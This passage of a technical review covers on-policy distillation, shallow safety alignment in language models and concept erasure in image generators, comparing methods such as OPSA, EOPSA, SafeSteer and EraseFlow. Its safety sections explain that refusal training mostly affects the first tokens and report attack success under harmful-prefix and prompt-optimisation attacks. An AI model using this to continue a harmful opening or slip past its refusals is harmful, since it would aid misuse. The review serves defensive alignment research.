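where disagreement is the absolute difference between the two models' log-probabilities for each token written. The weight starts at 1 and falls toward 0, most quickly where the models disagree strongly. With a Qwen3-30B teacher and a Qwen3-4B student, accuracy on the 2025 AIME after ten training steps was 49.3%, against 42.4% with equal weights. By the end of training the gap had narrowed to 1.7 points, so most of the benefit was speed.

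### Lost diversity in self-distillation

A model can also act as its own teacher if it receives extra information, such as a correct solution to the problem. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) shows how this can narrow the range of solutions the model finds.

Suppose that a problem has two correct solutions, and the model produces the common one four times as often as the rare one. Reinforcement learning gives both the same reward, so its ideal solution keeps the ratio at 4 to 1. In self-distillation, the teacher sees one correct solution, and this raises the probability of similar answers. With $\pi_0$ for the original model, $y^+$ for the sampled solution and $\beta$ for the strength of a penalty on moving away from $\pi_0$, the ideal result is

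$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y^+}\ln\frac{\pi_0(y\mid y^+)}{\pi_0(y)}\right).$$

If an example of a similar solution doubles an answer's probability and an example of the other solution halves it, the ratio of the common solution's probability to the other's rises from 4 to about 9, without any penalty. This happens because the common solution is the teacher's example four times out of five. The ratio can grow again if later examples come from the updated model.

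Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B to find paths in graphs with several valid routes, some shorter than others. The self-distilled model did well on its first attempt, but further attempts rarely solved new problems. On a test set where removed connections blocked some routes, it solved none of the problems, whereas reinforcement learning with an added reward for variety produced much more diverse paths. On four sets of science questions, self-distillation again beat reinforcement learning on the first attempt but gained less from further attempts.

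The formula applies to a teacher given a sampled solution, so it doesn't show that every on-policy method has this problem. Reverse KL can also reduce variety with a separate teacher. In long training runs by Zhao and colleagues, it raised average accuracy but slightly lowered the share of problems that the student solved in at least one of several attempts.

### Bridges and gardens

It may also be possible to reduce exposure bias without training on the student's text. A student learning from teacher-written answers can be trained to match either the token the teacher wrote (a hard label) or the teacher's full next-token distribution (a soft label). Soft labels contain more information, but Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, found that combining the hard-label and soft-label losses consistently produced better students than using soft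 labels alone.

They measured exposure bias as the student's distance from the teacher on student-written prefixes minus its distance on teacher-written ones. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, adding hard labels made the student fit the teacher worse on the teacher's prefixes, but the reduction in exposure bias more than made up for this.

Their explanation divides prefixes into two kinds. At a bridge, the next token has to be right, such as a plus or minus sign in a derivation. At a garden, several tokens would do, such as "great" or "excellent" in a conversation. To tell them apart, imagine that the teacher writes everything except one token $a$, which we force at prefix $s$. The sensitivity $\kappa(a\mid s)$ is the resulting increase in the student's average distance from the teacher over the prefixes reached, divided by the probability of reaching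 $s$. A prefix is a bridge if its sensitivities add up to more than a chosen threshold. Under some conditions,

$$\text{exposure bias}\le\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{teacher}}\left[\sum_a\kappa(a\mid s)\,|q(a\mid s)-p(a\mid s)|+C\Big(\sum_a|q(a\mid s)-p(a\mid s)|\Big)^2\right],$$

where $C$ is a constant. Small errors in the student's probabilities therefore count heavily at bridges and very little at gardens.

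On this account, hard labels help at bridges because they concentrate the student's probability on one token, while soft labels help at gardens because they preserve the alternatives. Suppose an answer contains 50 bridges. If the student leaves 2% of its probability on wrong tokens at each bridge, it gets all 50 right 36% of the time. If it leaves 0.5%, it gets them all right 78% of the time.

The argument depends on limited data or a limited student. With enough samples, training on hard labels has the same optimum as training on soft labels with forward KL, because a teacher that gives the wrong sign a probability of 2% also generates it 2% of the time. In practice, the student is trained on only one token after most long prefixes, which can make it more confident than the teacher. If this extra confidence explains the improvement, sampling a soft-label student at a lower temperature should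 have some of the same effect.

Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues also developed versions that adjust the mixture at each prefix, for instance according to the teacher's confidence. They tested seven pairs of models on reasoning and coding, and report better results than on-policy distillation with 9.7 times less training compute.

### Is exposure bias the reason for the gains?

If a student can drift less after training only on the teacher's prefixes, an improvement from on-policy distillation doesn't by itself show that the student's own prefixes were responsible. In the agent experiments with the 4B teacher, ReOPD scored 11 points higher than fine-tuning on the teacher's runs, although both used histories that the teacher had written. Letting the student write the whole history, as ordinary on-policy distillation does, gave no further improvement. Drift across turns therefore can't explain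 the 11 points. Drift within a turn might explain them, because ReOPD students wrote their own tokens within each turn, but the two methods also differed in their targets, KL direction and learning rate.

Denser targets probably explain part of the method's advantage over reinforcement learning with a single reward. They can't explain the differences in the experiments that crossed prefix source with KL direction, because every student in those experiments learned from full distributions. Piskorz and colleagues also repeated their comparison with targets estimated from single sampled tokens, and forward KL still worked about equally well with either source of prefixes.

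The clearest remaining sign of exposure bias is the 3.6-point difference that Zhao and colleagues found in 4,096-token training. It remained when they held the teacher, the KL direction and the number of steps constant, and it was absent at 128 tokens. However, it comes from one small student on mathematics problems, and it measures accuracy instead of drift. A stronger test would also measure each student's error on its own text as the text grows longer. It would use a judge other than the teacher, because a student trained to agree with the teacher will look better by the teacher's standard even where the teacher is wrong.

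## Safety experiments in language models

A model that continues its own mistakes can also continue a harmful opening, whether it sampled that opening by chance or someone else supplied it. Safety alignment includes training models to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that this training mainly changed the first few tokens of a response, so a response with a harmful opening tended to remain harmful. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment.

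### Why safety training stayed shallow

Qi and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, two open-weight models now several generations old, with and without safety training. On 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. The researchers then inserted "I apologize, but I cannot" at the start of responses from the versions without safety training. The share of harmful responses fell from 69% to 2% for Llama and from 85% to 1% for Gemma. A model can therefore look safe after learning only how to begin a refusal, because it has already learned from ordinary text how refusals continue.

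To test whether safety training had taken this shortcut, the researchers compared how the two versions of each model predicted each token of harmful answers to the same requests. The KL divergence between their predictions was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. The safety-trained models also lost most of their protection once a response had begun harmfully, and the share of harmful responses rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as that opening got longer.

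The usual kinds of safety training give a model little practice at recovering from a harmful opening. Supervised fine-tuning uses responses that people wrote, and people rarely write a response that starts to comply and then refuses. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own responses, but a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever writes a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing one. Training on the model's own output removes the mismatch between training and ordinary use, but it doesn't cover prefixes that the model didn't write.

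The exact correction rule would also make a risky opening less likely, through its future-safety factor, but it corrects every later token as well.

### Training on recoveries

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues propose training on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This resembles DAgger, except that the researchers write the bad prefixes instead of collecting them from the learner. They report that this training moved the model further from its unaligned version at later positions in harmful text, and that it often made the model more robust to several common attacks. Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary but not sufficient for robust defences.

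*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, by introducing the pairs in stages. To test how far into a response the effect of training reaches, the paper measures how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. At token positions 20 to 100, average suppression was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after the staged version. Total suppression was about three times as large after the staged version in all three models tested.

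The staged version also resisted attacks on the opening better, which matters more than the suppression figures. Preference training is designed to lower the probability of rejected responses, so a large drop on that kind of text is partly a direct result of the objective. The drop also doesn't show what the model would write instead of the suppressed tokens.

### OPSA: a safety instruction as the teacher

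On-policy distillation could produce recovery examples automatically, because the teacher supplies a target after whatever the student has written. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to safety with a method called OPSA. The "safety tax" is the loss of reasoning ability that often comes with safety training.

The teacher is a frozen copy of the student that receives an extra instruction before each prompt. On harmful prompts the instruction is to refuse, and on harmless ones it is to help. The student writes a response without the instruction, and training moves its predictions toward the teacher's at every token. With $q_\theta$ for the student, $q_0$ for the frozen copy, $c_x$ for the instruction that goes with prompt $x$, and $y_{<t}$ for the response before position $t$, the loss is

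$$L(\theta)=\sum_x\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(q_0(\cdot\mid c_x,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

The formula uses forward KL, but the main runs used an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL. Early in training, the student's responses to harmful prompts often contain harmful text, so it can learn from the teacher's targets how to recover. As the student learns to refuse, harmful prefixes become rare in its rollouts, and training has the same limit that Qi and colleagues described for reinforcement learning.

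Before comparing methods, Fu and colleagues examined where in a response the instruction changes the model's predictions. Using Qwen3-0.6B before safety training, they sampled 500 responses to harmful prompts and compared the model's predictions with and without the instruction. The difference peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was also large at particular tokens, such as words that open a compliant answer and marks that format a title. They interpret this as a sign that a short early window determines whether the model complies.

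The main baseline, ThinkSafe, also uses the model's own refusals. It instructs the model to refuse, removes unsafe responses with a classifier, and uses the rest for ordinary fine-tuning. The safety score in the table is 100 minus the average of five failure rates, three for answering harmful requests and two for refusing harmless ones.

| Model | Before training | ThinkSafe | OPSA | OPSA's safety gain over ThinkSafe | OPSA's reasoning gain over ThinkSafe |
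|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.78 | 82.69 | 88.18 | 5.49 | 3.66 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.42 | 89.85 | 92.90 | 3.05 | 4.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.28 | 96.08 | 96.38 | 0.30 | 3.27 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.76 | 69.23 | 78.08 | 8.85 | 3.33 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 66.98 | 90.80 | 93.12 | 2.32 | 0.70 |

The combined score improved for both models, but for largely different reasons. About 60% of the gain on Qwen3-0.6B came from a single test of harmless prompts, on which false refusals fell from 24% to 8%. On the same test, false refusals by Qwen3-1.7B rose from 8% to 21%, and its overall gain came from answering fewer harmful requests.

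Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with ThinkSafe to isolate the effect of on-policy training, but the two methods differ in their targets as well as their prefixes. ThinkSafe trains on one written token at each position, while OPSA trains on the teacher's whole distribution. An ablation on Qwen3-0.6B changed only the direction of the KL, with safety scores of 88.8 for forward, 88.5 for reverse and 88.2 for the mixture. All three versions trained on the student's own rollouts, so the ablation does not separate the effect of the targets from that of the prefixes. That would also require training on the teacher's full distributions along ThinkSafe's stored responses. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar experiment for mathematics, testing each prefix source with each KL direction. Without such a test for safety, richer targets could explain much of OPSA's gain.

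OPSA did best against an attack that supplies the start of a harmful response, where one would expect training on bad prefixes to help. The attack succeeded in at most 3.6% of attempts against any of the five OPSA models, compared with up to 14.3% for ThinkSafe. OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe in three of the five models against an attack that keeps rewriting the request based on the model's answers.

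The method also depends on finding an instruction that works. Fu and colleagues generated 30 candidates and measured how often each turned an unsafe response into a safe one. They then trained three models with three of these instructions each. In Qwen3-0.6B, the weakest instruction made 11% of unsafe responses safe, and the model trained with it still answered 73% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. The strongest made 78% safe, and the model trained with it answered 5%. In the detailed results, Qwen3-0.6B's false refusals on one test also rose, from 0.3% with the weakest instruction to about 24% with the strongest, although Fu and colleagues write that over-refusal did not rise correspondingly.

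### EOPSA: when the teacher can't recover either

A teacher that is only the same model with an added instruction may itself struggle to recover from a bad start. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, tested this by letting the student write the first $t$ tokens of a response to a harmful prompt and the teacher write the rest. The teacher rescue rate is the share of the resulting responses that are safe:

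$$\mathrm{TRR}_t=\Pr(\text{safe response}\mid\text{student writes tokens }1\text{ to }t,\ \text{teacher continues}).$$

Before training, this rate fell steeply as the student's part got longer. The same thing happened in mathematics when a stronger teacher had to finish a weak student's answers.

This result also changes how to read the 500-response analysis. If the teacher tends to go along with a harmful response after a hundred tokens, its predictions there will resemble the student's. A small KL between them late in a response can therefore mean that the teacher has failed too, even if safety still depends on the tokens that follow.

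One of EOPSA's two changes to on-policy distillation is to limit how much of a response the student writes during training. Every 50 steps, the program sets the limit to the longest of 128, 256 or 1,024 tokens at which the teacher rescue rate is at least 75%. In the run that Liu, Sun and colleagues describe, the limit rose from 128 to 1,024 at step 50. It rose because the student's openings became safer, which left the teacher less to rescue. The teacher can't have become better at recovering, because its weights are frozen.

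The other change is to train only on selected tokens. About 8% of tokens carried 80% of the total KL, but most of those tokens were unrelated to safety. At many of them, the teacher differed from the student only in its verb or preposition. EOPSA therefore compares the most probable next token under the two models, using word lists that another language model prepared. It keeps a position if, for example, the teacher would write "But" where the student would continue the task, or if either would write a word such as "illegal".

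Liu, Sun and colleagues tested both changes on Qwen3-1.7B with the same number of training steps:

| Training | Harmful requests resisted | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score | Trained tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 0.2% | 62.8 | – |
| All tokens, fixed limit of 4,096 | 83.5% | 6.8% | 60.5 | 654 |
| All tokens, adjusted limit | 86.1% | 6.8% | 60.5 | 473 |
| Selected tokens, fixed limit | 89.2% | 7.4% | 61.2 | 9 |
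| Selected tokens, adjusted limit (EOPSA) | 91.2% | 6.2% | 61.7 | 7 |

Training on about 2% of the tokens beat training on all of them, and token selection accounts for most of the difference. The evidence that long rollouts make results worse is weaker. With fixed limits on rollout length and no token selection, the share of harmful requests resisted was 80.3% at 32 tokens, 85.1% at 512, 82.8% at 1,024 and 83.5% at 4,096. If unreliable advice late in the response were the main problem, the share should have been lowest at 4,096 tokens, but it was lowest at 32.

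Training on poorly chosen tokens still improved resistance substantially. With the limit fixed at 128, training on all tokens raised resistance from 54.4% to 84.2%. Training on a random 2% of the tokens raised it to 80.4%, achieving 87% of that improvement. Training on the 2% with the highest KL gave 85.3%, and selecting tokens by meaning gave 90.0%. In another run, resistance reached 75.6% with training only at positions where both models' top choices were function words or punctuation.

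There are two likely reasons. The loss compares whole distributions, so the teacher can still give extra probability to refusal words at positions where its top choice is "the". An update at one token also changes predictions at the others, because all positions share the same weights. Selecting tokens well clearly helps, but the success of sparse training doesn't show that only the selected tokens matter for safety.

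When Liu, Sun and colleagues replaced the frozen teacher with the current student every 100 steps and trained on all tokens, resistance rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but the reasoning score fell from 60.5 to 55.4. Token selection achieved about the same safety with a much smaller drop in the reasoning score.

### SafeSteer and the wrong fifty words

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) built a teacher by changing a model's internal activations instead of giving it an instruction. They compared its activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal, then added that direction at every token. The resulting teacher keeps refusing throughout a response, even when the request is harmless.

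Distilling this teacher directly would teach the student to refuse too much. SafeSteer limits the loss to 50 tokens of the vocabulary, at every position in the student's responses. To choose them, the teacher writes refusals to harmless requests. At each of the first few positions, the program finds the 200 tokens whose probability the steering raises most and gives each one a vote. The 50 tokens with the most votes form the set $\mathcal S$, and with $q$ for the student and $p$ for the teacher, the loss at prefix $s$ is

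$$\sum_{v\in\mathcal S}q(v\mid s)\ln\frac{q(v\mid s)}{p(v\mid s)}.$$

Leaving out the rest of the vocabulary changes where this loss reaches its minimum. Full reverse KL is lowest when the student matches the teacher, but each term here is lowest when $q(v\mid s)=p(v\mid s)/e$, about 37% of the teacher's probability. The loss therefore raises the probability of a refusal word that the student almost never writes, but only to a level well below the teacher's. This may help explain why SafeSteer did so little damage to other abilities. When Li and colleagues rescaled the 50 probabilities to add up to 1, safety improved in three of four models, but general ability fell in all four.

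Training used only 100 harmful requests. The average attack success rate across seven benchmarks fell from 2.9% to 0.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. It fell only slightly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 3.8% to 3.5%.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Li and colleagues also chose the 50 tokens from the unsteered model's responses, which produced a list made up largely of paragraph breaks. Training on that list raised attack success on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 1.0% to 75.0%. The model had learned to insert blank lines instead of refusing. Changing the probability of apparently neutral tokens thus removed most of its protection.

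Li and colleagues blame shallow alignment, arguing that the unsteered model can't sustain a refusal beyond the first few tokens. That explanation seems incomplete, because the requests used to choose the tokens were harmless. An unsteered model would normally answer them, so its responses would contain few refusals at any depth. A paragraph break may have scored highly because it is a natural place for the steered model to abandon an answer it has already begun. Li and colleagues also say that the collapse was most pronounced in this model. The result shows that the choice of text used to find safety tokens matters a great deal, but it is only indirect evidence about alignment depth.

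The number of positions used in the selection also affected which words made the list. Using only the first token of each refusal produced words like "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", while using seven tokens shifted the list toward "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful". Li and colleagues describe the second list as a step toward deep alignment. This shift is promising, but it doesn't by itself show that the trained model recovers better from a bad start.

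### Are the first tokens where safety is decided?

These experiments seem to conflict. The useful training signal is in a few tokens, many of them early, yet a model whose training covers only the opening has little protection once the opening goes wrong. The conflict is partly resolved because the few useful tokens don't have to be the first ones. In a worked example from EOPSA, the program kept 8 of the first 128 tokens. Liu, Sun and colleagues list four of them, at positions 45, 59, 82 and 118, all after the window in which the OPSA signal had faded.

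Ordinary safety benchmarks also can't show how much of the response needs training. A student that trained on only 32 tokens of each response resisted 80.3% of harmful requests, but in such tests the model writes its own opening. Attacks on the opening are more informative, and their results are mixed. OPSA did well in its own tests with supplied openings, but Liu, Sun and colleagues found a weakness using an attack that searches for text to force a harmful start. Qwen3-4B resisted 79% of these attacks before any of this training, 63% after OPSA, 83% after EOPSA and 88% after ThinkSafe. Each of these four percentages comes from 100 requests.

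The opening of a response affects what follows. When Qi and colleagues changed only the first words of a base model's responses, most of the harmful responses disappeared. But ordinary training would concentrate on the opening even if safety could also be decided later. Suppose a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, but gives the next correct word 0.95 once the refusal has begun. The log-loss gradient on the correct word's score has magnitude 0.98 at the first position and only 0.05 at the next. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that if a model tends to continue a response in the way it began, the gradients of fine-tuning and DPO stay concentrated on early tokens, and predictions at later positions remain close to the base model's.

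*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) goes further and claims that autoregressive training has this limitation whatever the alignment method. That is probably too strong, because staged preference training had effects far beyond the opening. The theorem also suggests that the limitation can be avoided by training on text that breaks the harmful pattern at late positions, as recovery examples do.

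The model also still has information late in a harmful response that it could use to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a response and examined the model's internal state at the marker. This state distinguished harmful from harmless responses more clearly as the response got longer. The states at ordinary generated tokens gave a much weaker signal. This suggests that the model fails to correct later tokens mainly because training has not connected this information to its next prediction.

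Changing the response format can also change where in the response safety training has its effect. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model has to assess a request and state a decision before it replies. The difference between versions with and without safety training was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision token, and then faded. The concentration of the effect in the early tokens of a response is therefore at least partly a result of how developers train the model. The reply still depended heavily on the single stated decision, and overwriting it could make the reply safer or less safe.

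## Concept-erasure experiments in image models

Developers usually want an image generator to draw the requested scene without one thing, such as nudity, blood or a company's logo, rather than refuse a harmful request outright as a language model can. Concept erasure tries to do this by changing the generator's weights. Users who run a published model on their own machines can switch off a separate safety filter, but erased content is harder to bring back. Several recent methods train on whole generation paths instead of single steps. These methods erase more, and their developers credit part of the improvement to training on whole paths, but the experiments so far don't show that this is the reason.

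### Image tokens and reversed guidance

An autoregressive image model needs a fixed vocabulary of image tokens. A separate network divides each training image into a grid and replaces each cell with the closest token. Liquid, an open model that handles both text and images, has 8,192 image tokens. A 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 tokens, each standing for a patch of roughly 16 by 16 pixels. Liquid generates these tokens one at a time, starting at the top left, and a decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

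Banning a list of tokens would not work for erasing a concept from an autoregressive image model, because a red patch can belong to a soft-drink can or a sunset, and many different tokens look almost the same once decoded. Erasure methods therefore need another way to tell which predictions lead to the unwanted content.

Most of them adapt guidance, a common technique for making images follow their prompts more closely. At each step the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and then exaggerates the difference. ESD, a method from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), reverses the direction. Let $z_c$ be the scores that a frozen copy of the model, the teacher, gives to the possible next tokens under the concept prompt $c$, and $z_\varnothing$ its scores under an empty prompt. The target is

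$$z_{\text{target}}=z_\varnothing-\eta\,(z_c-z_\varnothing),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. A second copy, the student, learns to make this prediction when it receives the concept prompt. (ESD itself works on diffusion models, where $z$ is a prediction of noise, but the formula is the same.)

The target probability is proportional to $p_\varnothing\,(p_\varnothing/p_c)^{\eta}$. Suppose the next patch can only be red or grey, and the teacher gives red a probability of 0.8 under the prompt "Coca-Cola logo" and 0.5 under the empty prompt. With $\eta=2$, the weights are $0.5\times(0.5/0.8)^2\approx0.195$ for red and $0.5\times(0.5/0.2)^2=3.125$ for grey, so the target gives red a probability of about 6%. Where the prompt doesn't affect the teacher's prediction, the target equals that prediction, so the student's prediction doesn't need to change.

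This correction takes account of what comes later in the image, unlike a ban on unsafe tokens. If the two predictions come from one consistent model of images and prompts, Bayes' rule implies, as it did for the conditioned model in the theory of token-level correction, that the ratio $p_c/p_\varnothing$ measures how much a token raises the chance that the finished picture will fit the concept prompt. The target therefore penalises a patch that begins a logo even if the patch looks harmless by itself.

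### Whole paths in diffusion models

Path-level erasure began with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of perhaps 50 steps, revising the whole picture each time. ESD trains at one randomly chosen step at a time. *EraseFlow* (Kusumba, Patel and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier methods damaged image quality or failed under attack because they trained on single steps rather than the whole path.

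EraseFlow uses a safe prompt as an anchor, such as "fully dressed" when the target is nudity. The model generates an image from the anchor prompt and stores the noisy versions along the way, $\hat x_T,\dots,\hat x_0$. Training then makes the same path likely under the unsafe prompt $c$ by minimising a trajectory-balance loss:

$$\Big(\ln Z+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta(\hat x_{t-1}\mid\hat x_t,c)-\ln\beta-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln q(\hat x_t\mid\hat x_{t-1})\Big)^2 .$$

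Here $p_\theta$ is the model's probability for a denoising step, $q$ is the probability of adding the noise back, $\beta$ is a fixed reward for safe paths, and $Z$ is a learned constant. The loss comes from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward.

In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an attack that tunes prompts to bring back erased nudity succeeded 33.9% of the time after EraseFlow and 78.8% after ESD. Training took about 3 minutes for EraseFlow and 45 for ESD. EraseFlow did not reduce image quality as measured by the usual metric, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of two collections of images and is lower when they are more alike. It was 17.9 after EraseFlow and 18.9 for the unedited model.

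Kusumba and colleagues also prove that if the loss reaches zero, the unsafe prompt produces exactly the images that the safe prompt originally produced. The proof assumes that the original model already satisfies the balance condition under the safe prompt, with the same constant reward. A model that satisfies this condition generates images in proportion to their reward, so it would have to generate all safe images equally often because the reward is constant. No real generator does this, so the guarantee has little bearing on actual training.

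EraseFlow is also only loosely a "whole trajectory" method, because it trains on just 20 steps of each path to save memory. It uses 10 random steps from the first 40 and all of the last 10, which worked better than using only early steps or choosing steps uniformly at random.

### The same result without the balance condition

The square in the trajectory-balance loss couples the steps. The gradient of the loss is the sum of the log-likelihood gradients for each step, multiplied by twice the expression inside the square, so the rest of the path affects a step only through this multiplier. If the multiplier keeps the same sign and stays large, training does little more than raise the likelihood of each step on the safe path.

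In *GEM*, Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) show that this is roughly what happens in practice with FLUX, a newer kind of generator that follows a deterministic path from noise to image. The recommended settings for FLUX set $\ln\beta$ to 25 while $\ln Z$ stays near zero, so the expression inside the square remains negative throughout training. When they deliberately moved the expression past zero, image quality collapsed soon afterwards.

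They then simplified the loss in stages until they had a plain regression at each step,

$$\sum_t w_t\,\big\|v_\theta(\hat x_t,c)-v_0(\hat x_t,a)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $v_\theta$ and $v_0$ are the directions in which the student and the teacher would move the image, $a$ is the anchor prompt and $w_t$ is a weight. Nothing in this sum links one step to another. On Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts that researchers optimised to get past the safeguards of an older model, a classifier found nudity in 44.9% of images after training with the plain regression and in 42.5% after the full loss. The unedited model's figure was 63.9%. On two other sets the simplified version did slightly better. So EraseFlow's success on FLUX doesn't depend on the trajectory-balance condition, although both versions still train on many steps of the same path.

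GEM, the method that Grebe and colleagues built on this result, adds a push away from the unwanted content. At each of the first 10 of 28 steps, it compares the student's direction with the teacher's direction under the anchor prompt and under the unsafe prompt. If these distances are $d_{\text{safe}}$ and $d_{\text{unsafe}}$, the loss is

$$\max(0,\;d_{\text{safe}}-\eta\,d_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

Grebe and colleagues classify four methods by the path they train on and by whether each update uses one step or several. The table adds their results for erasing nudity from FLUX. T2I-RiskyPrompt is a set of human-checked risky prompts. FID here measures the distance from the unedited model's images.

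| Method | Path comes from | Steps per update | Ring-A-Bell | T2I-RiskyPrompt | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 63.9% | 51.6% | 0 |
| ESD | Unsafe prompt | One | 62.1% | 46.9% | 4.1 |
| Concept Ablation | Safe prompt | One | 47.2% | 32.8% | 8.1 |
| EraseFlow | Safe prompt | Several | 42.5% | 36.7% | 8.3 |
| GEM | Unsafe prompt | Several | 28.8% | 19.6% | 8.2 |

Concept Ablation and EraseFlow are the most similar pair, because both pull the student toward the safe prediction along a safe path. EraseFlow left less nudity than Concept Ablation on five of six prompt sets, so training on several steps may help somewhat. But EraseFlow also changed more of the network's layers, and its advantage is small compared with the 14-point gap between EraseFlow and GEM on Ring-A-Bell.

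GEM's advantage seems to come largely from the push. In runs that all used the first five steps, the researchers varied only $\eta$. Without the push, nudity appeared in 67.0% of Ring-A-Bell images, slightly more than before erasure. At $\eta=1$ it appeared in 9.1%, although FID rose from 3.5 to 16.0. Using more steps per update had no consistent benefit.

### Windows and preferences in token-based models

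The earliest attempts to apply these methods to token-based generators worked poorly. In *EAR*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied ESD to randomly chosen patches in Janus-Pro, another open model for text and images. Image quality fell, and a model trained to erase "nudity" still responded to "naked".

Their own method starts from pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain the concept. The student receives the prompt with the concept and learns to match what the frozen model computes for the other prompt. The program adds up the loss over a window $W$ of neighbouring tokens before making an update:

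$$L_W=\sum_{t\in W}\big\|h_t^{\text{student}}-h_t^{\text{replacement}}\big\|^2 ,$$

where $h_t$ is a model's internal prediction at token $t$. If $L_W$ is below a threshold, the program skips the window, on the assumption that this part of the image has little to do with the concept. The best window was 24 tokens for Van Gogh's style, 48 for churches and 100 for nudity.

Fan and colleagues say that windows let the model use context across patches. The formula doesn't support much of this, because the loss is a plain sum, so its gradient is the sum of the single-token gradients. A longer window therefore mainly makes updates fewer and less noisy. Only the threshold applies to the window as a whole. Processing windows in order also worked better than sampling patches at random, which may be a real effect of order, but the paper gives no figures for this comparison.

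EAR removed well-defined concepts but damaged the images when the concept was broad. Erasing churches reduced their share of images from 100% to 11% and raised FID, where lower is better, from 25.4 to 29.6. Erasing Van Gogh's style reduced its share to 8% and raised FID to 32.3. Erasing nudity reduced the number of nude images from 888 to 382 on 1,539 prompts that hint at it, and FID doubled to 50.4.

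*VCE* (2025) uses preference training on pairs of images that differ in the unwanted concept. Such training normally compares the total log-probabilities of two complete sequences, so the loss applies to the whole image, unlike a loss summed over windows.

### How Obliviate works

Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVIATE*, combine reversed guidance with training on complete token sequences. Each update has four steps:

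1. The frozen teacher generates a full image from the concept prompt, for example "Coca-Cola logo".
2. The teacher reads this finished sequence twice, once with the concept prompt and once with an empty one, and predicts the next token at every position.
3. The program combines the two predictions into a target at each position, using the formula for reversed guidance.
4. The student reads the same sequence with the concept prompt, and the update moves its predictions toward the targets.

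With $\hat x_{<k}$ for the tokens of the teacher's image before position $k$, $N$ for the number of tokens and $q_\theta$ for the student, the loss is

$$L=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{target}}(\cdot\mid\hat x_{<k})\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot\mid\hat x_{<k},c)\big).$$

Both of the teacher's predictions use the same partial image. According to Shakibania and colleagues, earlier work generated one image with the prompt and another without it, then compared predictions at the same position. By the middle of the sequence, one picture might show a can and the other a beach, so the predictions would differ because the scenes were unrelated. In a test on Liquid, training with separate images spoiled the pictures well before the Coca-Cola logo disappeared.

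The student also learns from the whole target distribution at each position instead of a single token. In an experiment on Liquid that changed only this, FID rose from 14.2 before erasure to 15.4 with the KL loss and 23.2 with cross-entropy on single target tokens. The choice of loss had a much smaller effect on erasure. On the Ring-A-Bell prompts, a detector found nudity in 3.15% of images with KL and 5.26% with cross-entropy, and cross-entropy did slightly better on one of the other three prompt sets.

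The cause of the difference in quality depends on how the program picks the single token. If it samples from the target distribution, the single-token target differs from the full distribution only in noise, as with hard and soft labels in distillation. If it always takes the most probable token, the student also learns to favour one of many equally good tokens, for example in a patch of plain sky. The paper's definition allows both methods. The large rise in FID would be expected if the program always took the most probable token, but noisy updates could also damage the images.

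### Results and failures

The table gives the share of images in which the detector found nudity. Negative prompting steers each image away from the concept during generation without changing the model's weights. For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers inserted the concept into 1,000 harmless prompts and trained the model to produce the original harmless images. They measured FID on a separate set of general prompts.

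| Model | Method | Ring-A-Bell | T2I-RiskyPrompt | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | None | 91.58% | 45.82% | 14.24 |
| Liquid | Negative prompting | 35.79% | 17.67% | 16.24 |
| Liquid | Supervised fine-tuning | 45.26% | 27.26% | 14.60 |
| Liquid | Obliviate | 3.15% | 3.73% | 15.41 |
| Janus-Pro | None | 55.79% | 62.08% | 12.39 |
| Janus-Pro | Negative prompting | 18.95% | 18.47% | 13.74 |
| Janus-Pro | EAR | 11.58% | 28.33% | 31.63 |
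| Janus-Pro | Obliviate | 1.05% | 18.11% | 12.31 |

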